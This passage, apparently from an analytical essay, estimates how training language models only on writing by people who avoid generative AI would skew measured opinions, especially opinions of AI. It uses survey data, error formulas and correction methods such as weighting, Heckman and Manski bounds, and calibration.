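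The comparison probably overstates the effect of ordinary AI assistance, because the models wrote the AI answers without any person's draft or opinion to work from. An angry paragraph may still sound angry after a chatbot tidies it up. The comparison also cannot show whether the people who use AI held milder views to begin with.

Abdulhai and colleagues come closer to answering this. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a language model while the other 45 wrote without one. Essays written with heavy use of the model were nearly 70% more likely to take neither side than unassisted essays. For example, if 30 of every 100 unassisted essays were neutral, about 50 of every 100 heavily assisted ones would be.

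However, the experiment randomised only access to the model, and participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write, which would make heavy use look more neutralising than it is. Of the 55 people with access, 12 refused to let the model generate any of their essay. A detector would keep those 12 essays and the 45 from people without access, though only the 12 had turned AI down.

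## How far the selection shifts a measured value, and what correction can do

If a developer keeps only texts by people who never use generative AI, the resulting error depends on how many people use AI and how much they differ from those who don't. For any value or attitude, let u be the share of people who use AI, U the users' average and N the non-users' average. The average for the whole population is

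P = u × U + (1 − u) × N.

The developer sees only N. Subtracting P from it gives

error = N − P = u × (N − U).

The error in the collection of texts is therefore the share of users multiplied by the gap between non-users and users, assuming that every non-user counts equally. How fully a model absorbs the average view of its training text is a separate question.

### Two worked examples

Suppose that 30% of users and 50% of non-users expect AI to harm society. This split is hypothetical, but it fits the 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, in which 49% of adults used chatbots and 40% expected a negative effect. An estimate based only on non-users' texts would then be 50%, when the true figure is about 40%. The error equals the share of users multiplied by the gap between the two groups, which is 0.49 × 20, or 9.8 percentage points.

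The error for political party is much smaller. Bloom and Makridis found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025. If a sample had 100 people from each party, removing users at these rates would leave 72.2 Democrats and 77.5 Republicans. Democrats would then make up 48.2% of the sample instead of 50%, an error of 1.8 points. The parties differ by only one point on Pew's question about any chatbot use, so the error would be half a point.

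A 1.8-point error in party shares hardly affects estimates of other opinions. In the summer 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Replacing Democrats with Republicans in 1.8% of the population would lower the overall figure by 0.4 points (0.018 times the 22-point gap).

### Why the error grows as AI spreads

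With a fixed gap of 20 points, the error would be 5 points if a quarter of people used AI, 15 points if three quarters did and 18 points if 90% did. According to NORC, the share of American adults who used AI in their personal lives rose from 49% in April 2025 to 62% in November. That increase alone would raise the error from 9.8 to 12.4 points.

The gap is also likely to widen as indifferent people take up AI and committed refusers do not. In a group of 1,000 people who match the hypothetical split, 147 of the 490 users expect harm. The 510 non-users consist of 200 committed refusers, of whom 180 expect harm, and 310 people with no strong feelings, of whom 75 do. If all 310 start using AI and nobody changes their mind, 90% of the remaining non-users will expect harm, while the population figure will still be 40%. The error will grow from about 10 points to 50. This is an extreme case, since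 some of the 310 would never start, but it shows why an estimate of the error made in 2026 could soon be too low.

### Errors measured in surveys

Pew does not publish expectations of AI separately for users and non-users, but NORC and Annenberg do. NORC's non-users are the 38% of adults who never used AI in their personal lives. Annenberg's are those who had not used or interacted with it in the past month, which was 16% in early 2026 and 21% that summer. The last column gives the error, in percentage points, from sampling only non-users.

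| Opinion | Survey | Non-users | All adults | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some or a lot of trust in AI's information | NORC, Nov 2025 | 20% | 50% | −30 |
| AI will be good for medical research | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–Mar 2026 | 31% | 57% | −26 |
| AI will make society better | NORC, Nov 2025 | 19% | 37% | −18 |
| AI will be bad for the United States | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Jun–Jul 2026 | 54% | 39% | +15 |
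| AI will make society worse | NORC, Nov 2025 | 65% | 54% | +11 |
| AI will be bad for education | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Jun–Jul 2026 | 49% | 40% | +9 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Jun–Jul 2026 | 71% | 68% | +3 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Jun–Jul 2026 | 64% | 61% | +3 |
| AI will be bad for jobs | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Jun–Jul 2026 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
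| AI will be bad for privacy | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Jun–Jul 2026 | 68% | 69% | −1 |

Leaving out users causes the largest errors in measuring what people think AI is good for. It doesn't change the results on jobs and privacy, because users are as worried about these as everyone else. A model trained on non-users' writing would reflect the public's fears about AI fairly accurately but miss much of the public's optimism. This fits the earlier evidence that users stand out more for seeing benefits than for dismissing risks.

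The hypothetical gap of 20 points is about right. Annenberg's summer figures imply that 35% of users expected AI to be bad for the country, 19 points below the share of non-users. NORC's November figures imply that 48% of users expected a worse society, 17 points below the share of non-users.

These measurements are imprecise because the surveys reached few non-users. In Annenberg's February–March round, 46% of non-users and 42% of all adults expected AI to be bad for the country, a difference of 4 points, compared with 15 in the summer round. The earlier round included 195 non-users and the summer round 253, so each percentage for non-users has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The two rounds average about 10 points, close to NORC's 11, and 10 points is probably the best current estimate for questions about AI's overall effect.

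The error may be even larger in written text, because people with no opinion on AI seldom write about it. In Annenberg's earlier round, 23% of non-users were unsure how AI would affect the country, compared with 9% of all adults. Among those who had a view, about 60% of non-users and 46% of all adults expected a bad effect. Excluding people who were unsure therefore raises the error from 4 points to 14 in that round, and from 15 to 21 in the summer round.

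### Keeping unassisted texts by everyone

The error is far smaller if the developer also keeps what users write without AI. In the earlier example of 100 people who publish ten texts each, non-users were 31% of the authors and wrote 36% of the unassisted texts. If users and non-users differ by 20 points, keeping all the unassisted texts causes an error of 0.05 × 20, or one point. Keeping only non-users' texts would cause an error of 0.69 × 20, or 13.8 points.

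This advantage can disappear if refusers publish much more than other people. In the version of the example where five committed refusers published 50 texts each, they wrote 29% of the unassisted texts. If 95% of them and 37% of everyone else expect AI to do harm, people who expect harm make up 40% of the population but write 54% of those texts. A developer who knew who wrote each text could correct for this by counting each author once, but on the open web the author is often unknown.

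People also vary in how often they write with AI, so a simple division into users and non-users is too crude for a filter that selects individual texts. For moral opposition, a rough estimate can start from the grading task run by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, in which AI use fell by 42% for each standard deviation of moralization. Applied to writing, the chance that someone uses AI for a given text would be

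chance = c × 0.58^z,

where z is the person's moralization in standard deviations from the average and c is the chance for an average person. Suppose AI assists a quarter of all texts. If moralization follows a normal distribution, the authors of assisted texts average 0.545 standard deviations below the population, because 0.545 is −ln 0.58. The authors of all texts together average zero, so the average x for unassisted texts must satisfy

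0.25 × (−0.545) + 0.75 × x = 0,

which gives x = 0.18. The authors of unassisted texts would be 0.18 standard deviations more morally opposed to AI than the population. The most opposed fifth of people, who write 20% of all texts, would write about 24% of the unassisted ones.

The estimate assumes that the effect in a grading task carries over to writing, that everyone publishes the same amount and that the filter makes no mistakes. If the 42% applies to the odds, rather than the probability, of using AI, the shift is about 0.13. If AI assists 35% of texts, roughly the share Bestvater and colleagues report for recent English web pages, the shift rises to 0.29.

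Selection should shift general values much less than opinions of AI. Suppose that valuing tradition correlates at 0.2 with moralization and is otherwise unrelated to writing unassisted. The shift in tradition is then 0.2 × 0.18, or about 0.04 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, that is an error of between one and two percentage points, compared with about seven for moral opposition to AI.

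### Selection on the outcome

Collecting texts from people who avoid AI is a flawed way to learn what the public thinks of AI, because disliking AI is one of the reasons people avoid it. A restaurant that surveys only returning customers has the same problem, and will conclude that people like its food however many customers it asks.

The usual remedy for an unrepresentative sample is *weighting*, which counts some people or texts more than others so that the sample matches known population shares. If graduates are half the population but only 40% of the sample, each graduate counts 1.25 times. This works when the graduates in the sample hold the same views as the graduates who are missing.

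A hypothetical population of 100 graduates and 100 non-graduates shows when weighting succeeds and when it fails. In each group, 20 people morally oppose AI, and 90% of them write without it. Among the rest, 50% of graduates and 80% of non-graduates write without it.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Moral opponents who write without AI | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Others who write without AI | 40 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
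| Total in the sample | 58 | 82 |

Suppose also that 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates are Democrats, whether or not they write with AI. The next table compares the population with the sample before and after weighting by education.

| | Population | Sample | Weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 50% | 41.4% | 50% |
| Democrats | 50% | 48.3% | 50% |
| Moral opponents | 20% | 25.7% | 26.5% |

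Weighting fully corrects the share of Democrats because education was the only reason they were underrepresented. It slightly increases the error in moral opposition because it gives more weight to the graduates in the sample, who are more opposed to AI than the graduates who are missing.

The sample also creates a link between education and opposition to AI. Graduates and non-graduates are equally opposed in the population, but opponents are 31% of the sample's graduates (18 of 58) and 22% of its non-graduates (18 of 82). This difference arises only because, among people without objections, a larger share of graduates write with AI and are therefore missing from the sample. A researcher who overlooked this might conclude that education makes people object to AI.

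The real party gap behaves much like the one in the example. In Bloom and Makridis's regressions, holding education constant cut the Democrats' lead in frequent use from 4.8 to 0.8 points. Weighting by education should therefore cut the party error by about five sixths, from 1.8 points to about 0.3. Weighting by occupation and industry as well would probably overcorrect and leave slightly too many Democrats.

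A developer could in principle weight by moral opposition too. In the example, counting every opponent 20/18 times, every other graduate twice and every other non-graduate 1.25 times recovers the population exactly. But the developer would need to know who opposes AI and how likely opponents are to write without it. A survey that collected this information would already measure how many people oppose AI.

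Even ordinary weighting is difficult for text. A publisher's website may list a novelist's education, but few people who comment on recipes state their age, occupation or qualifications. The developer would have to recruit authors willing to provide these details, or guess them from the writing and accept the mistakes.

### What three statistical methods need

The economist James Heckman proposed a correction that models selection and opinion together, using one equation to predict who writes without AI and another to predict what people think. If the factors that the equations leave out are correlated, the correction uses that correlation to estimate how far the sample's average is from the population's. For example, when three quarters of texts remain in the sample, a correlation of 0.43 between moralization and the underlying tendency to write without AI would shift the average by 0.18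 standard deviations, the same shift as in the graded example.

Heckman's method needs information about people outside the sample and, in practice, a variable that affects whether people write with AI but not what they think of it. An employer's ban on chatbots may not qualify, because people who dislike AI may prefer such employers and the ban may itself change opinions. Randomly offering some people free access to a chatbot would be better, though the access could also change their views. Without such a variable, the result depends heavily on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, usually that they are normal, and the sample cannot confirm these assumptions.

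Charles Manski, also an economist, took the opposite approach and assumed as little as possible. His bounds show every population figure compatible with the data. In Annenberg's summer survey, non-users were 21% of adults, and 54% of them expected AI to be bad for the country. If no user agreed, the national figure would be 0.21 × 54%, or 11%. If every user agreed, it would be 90%. A developer who had only the non-users' views would know only that the national figure was between 11% and 90%.

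The bounds narrow if we assume that users are no more pessimistic than non-users, in which case the national figure cannot exceed 54%. That assumption seems plausible for users as a whole, but in the February–March round, light users were as pessimistic as non-users (47% and 46%). Without any assumption, the width of the bounds equals the share of people who are missing, so the bounds widen as AI spreads.

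The third method measures the damage instead of repairing it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any sample average is the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the answers, and ρ, the *data defect correlation*, is the correlation between being in the sample and giving a particular answer. In the hypothetical split, non-users are 51% of the population, σ is 0.49 and ρ is 0.204, so the error is 0.204 × 0.98 × 0.49 = 0.098, the same 9.8 points as before.

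The formula also shows that a large collection of text can be good evidence about party but almost useless for measuring opinions of AI. The answers of every non-user in the country would miss the true share of adults who expect harm by 9.8 points, which is the typical error of a random sample of only 25 adults. For party, the error is 1.8 points, which is typical of a random sample of about 800, close to the size of an ordinary opinion poll.

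Meng found a similar loss in polling before the 2016 American presidential election. Trump voters were slightly less likely to report their choice, with a correlation of about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people would be as accurate as a random sample of 400. The Annenberg and NORC surveys imply much larger correlations, from about 0.04 to 0.17, between not using AI and expecting it to do harm.

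More text does not solve the problem. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) addresses whether a biased sample becomes accurate once it is big enough. It does if it covers 99% of the population, but samples well short of that can keep nearly all their bias. The calculated margin of error still shrinks as the sample grows, so the wrong answer looks more certain.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, since everyone in it has been selected. To estimate ρ, a researcher needs a similar case in which the true value is known, such as a past election or a survey that covers both users and non-users. Meng also shows that weighting can increase the error. If the sample covers half the population and the weights have a standard deviation half as large as their average, they multiply the error by 1.22 when ρ stays the same, so they help only if they reduce ρ by more than about 18%.

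### The precedent of people who were offline

Survey researchers faced a similar problem when they moved questionnaires to the web, which excluded people who were offline. Pew Research Center's *Coverage Error in Internet Surveys* (2015) measured the effect in a panel whose members mostly answered online. Those who could not or would not do so, about 18% of the panel after weighting, usually answered by post. Pew compared the full panel's answers to 406 questions with those of the online members alone, weighting both groups to match the adult population.

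| Difference between online members and the full panel | Questions |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 114 |
| 1 point | 165 |
| 2 points | 74 |
| 3 points | 32 |
| 4 points | 12 |
| 5 points or more | 9 |

The nine largest errors all concerned internet or digital technology use. Based on the online members, an estimated 82% of Americans used the internet daily, when the true figure was 69%. Estimates of political views hardly changed, although the people who answered by post were older, poorer and more religious. Of this group, 46% attended religious services at least weekly, compared with 34% of the online members.

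This supports the expectation that leaving out AI users will distort measured opinions of AI much more than measured views on politics or religion. It is weaker evidence of how large the errors will be, because the online surveys left out a minority, whereas a collection of non-users' writing may leave out most people. With 18% missing, a one-point error means that the people included and those left out differ by about 6 points. The same difference would cause an error of about 3 points if 49% were missing and 4 or 5 points if 79% were.

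Errors that were small overall were also larger within some groups. Among people aged 65 and over, 48% of the full panel but only 38% of the online members were interested in reading the Bible. Among adults under 30, the full panel and the online members did not differ. An online survey would therefore have underestimated how much interest in the Bible rises with age. A collection of non-users' writing could similarly misrepresent how young and old people differ.

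The relationship between race and employment even reversed. Among the online members, Black adults were slightly more likely than white adults to have a job (65% and 61%), but in the full panel they were less likely (54% and 62%). This is a real example of the error in the hypothetical sample, where graduates wrongly appeared more opposed to AI.

People were offline mostly for reasons such as age and income, which weighting can partly correct for, although almost half of the postal respondents did use the internet and had not given an email address. But people who refuse AI on principle do so because of an opinion, so weighting should work less well for them than it did for people who were offline.

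Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise for AI, though it would be cheap for a polling organisation that has already asked the same panel about AI use and hundreds of other subjects. It could drop the users, reweight the rest and count how many answers change. The results would show which topics can safely be updated using non-users' writing.

### Commissioning unassisted writing from users

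The most direct remedy is to collect the missing writing. The developer would invite a random sample of adults, both users and non-users, to write without AI about subjects such as family, work or politics. Because everyone would write without AI, whether they usually avoid it would no longer determine who takes part.

A developer who already has non-users' texts could instead commission texts from users until the proportions match those among adults. With 49% of adults using AI, the developer would need 96 texts by users for every 100 by non-users. Under Annenberg's summer definition, which counts 79% as users, the developer would need 376.

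How well the remedy works depends on which users agree to take part. Frequent users may be the least willing to write without help, and they are also the most favourable to AI. In the same survey, 29% of heavy users and 40% of light users expected AI to be bad for the country. If only light users took part and stood in for all users, the national estimate would be 43% instead of 39%, which reduces the original 15-point error to 4 points. Some people would also break the rule and use a chatbot. Random samples have refusals too, and Pew's response rate was only 3%.

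Cost is another obstacle. Tice and colleagues used about 500 million tokens of new text, the equivalent of roughly a million 500-token essays. At $10 each, those essays would cost $10 million. A smaller collection might be enough, since Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers with 6,400 articles, though those were unusually repetitive. Commissioned essays also differ from what people write for their own reasons, since someone paid to write about tradition may express an opinion she would never have published.

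The developer could still use a small commissioned collection as a test. They would train one copy of the model on unassisted texts by users and another on the same amount of unassisted text by non-users, then ask both the same questions. The difference between the answers would be the gap in the error formula, measured in the model itself. If the two copies' answers matched on religion but differed on AI, the developer would know to distrust the model's answers about AI.

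### Calibrating to surveys

*Calibration* means adjusting the texts or the model's answers to match a reliable outside measurement, here a survey of randomly chosen people. Suppose half of the writers in a collection expect AI to do harm, but only 40% of the people surveyed do. The developer could make the collection match the survey by counting each pessimist's texts 0.8 times and everyone else's 1.2 times.

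Calibration corrects the result for the question it uses, but it may not correct the results for others. It gives extra weight to non-users who are relaxed about AI, who then stand in for the missing users. A pensioner who has never thought about chatbots may be no more worried than a programmer who uses one daily, yet know far less about what AI can do for medical research. Calibrating on several questions at once would help, but the developer would still have to assume that the match extends to questions no survey has asked.

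Estimates of opinions of AI should rely almost entirely on the survey. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality sources much more weight than their size suggests when combining them with large, flawed ones. Annenberg's summer survey of 1,320 people is about as precise as a simple random sample of 790. If the non-users' texts are as informative about opinions of AI as a random sample of 25 people, the best combination gives the survey about 97% of the weight. For party, where the texts are as informative as a random sample of about 800, each source would get about half.

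Developers also have to repeat the calibration, because some opinions change quickly. In the four months between Annenberg's two rounds, opposition to new data centres rose from 49% to 61%, while expectations of AI's overall effect hardly changed. A developer therefore cannot assume that all opinions about AI will change at the same pace.

### Leaving attitudes to AI to surveys

Opinions of AI strongly affect who writes without it, so it would be safer to measure those opinions by survey alone, and to consult the survey rather than the model about them. The developer could still use unassisted writing to update the model on religion, family or politics, where the expected errors are smaller.

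However, the updated model's output will still reflect some view of AI. Removing every text about AI is not neutral, since removing most of them changed the model's choices in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. It would also leave related opinions in place, such as distrust of technology companies or a belief that good writing requires struggle. It may be better to keep texts about AI in proportions that match the survey. Based on Annenberg's summer figures, that would mean roughly two pessimistic authors for every optimistic one. Authors who expect equal amounts of good and bad would be nearly as numerous as the pessimists.
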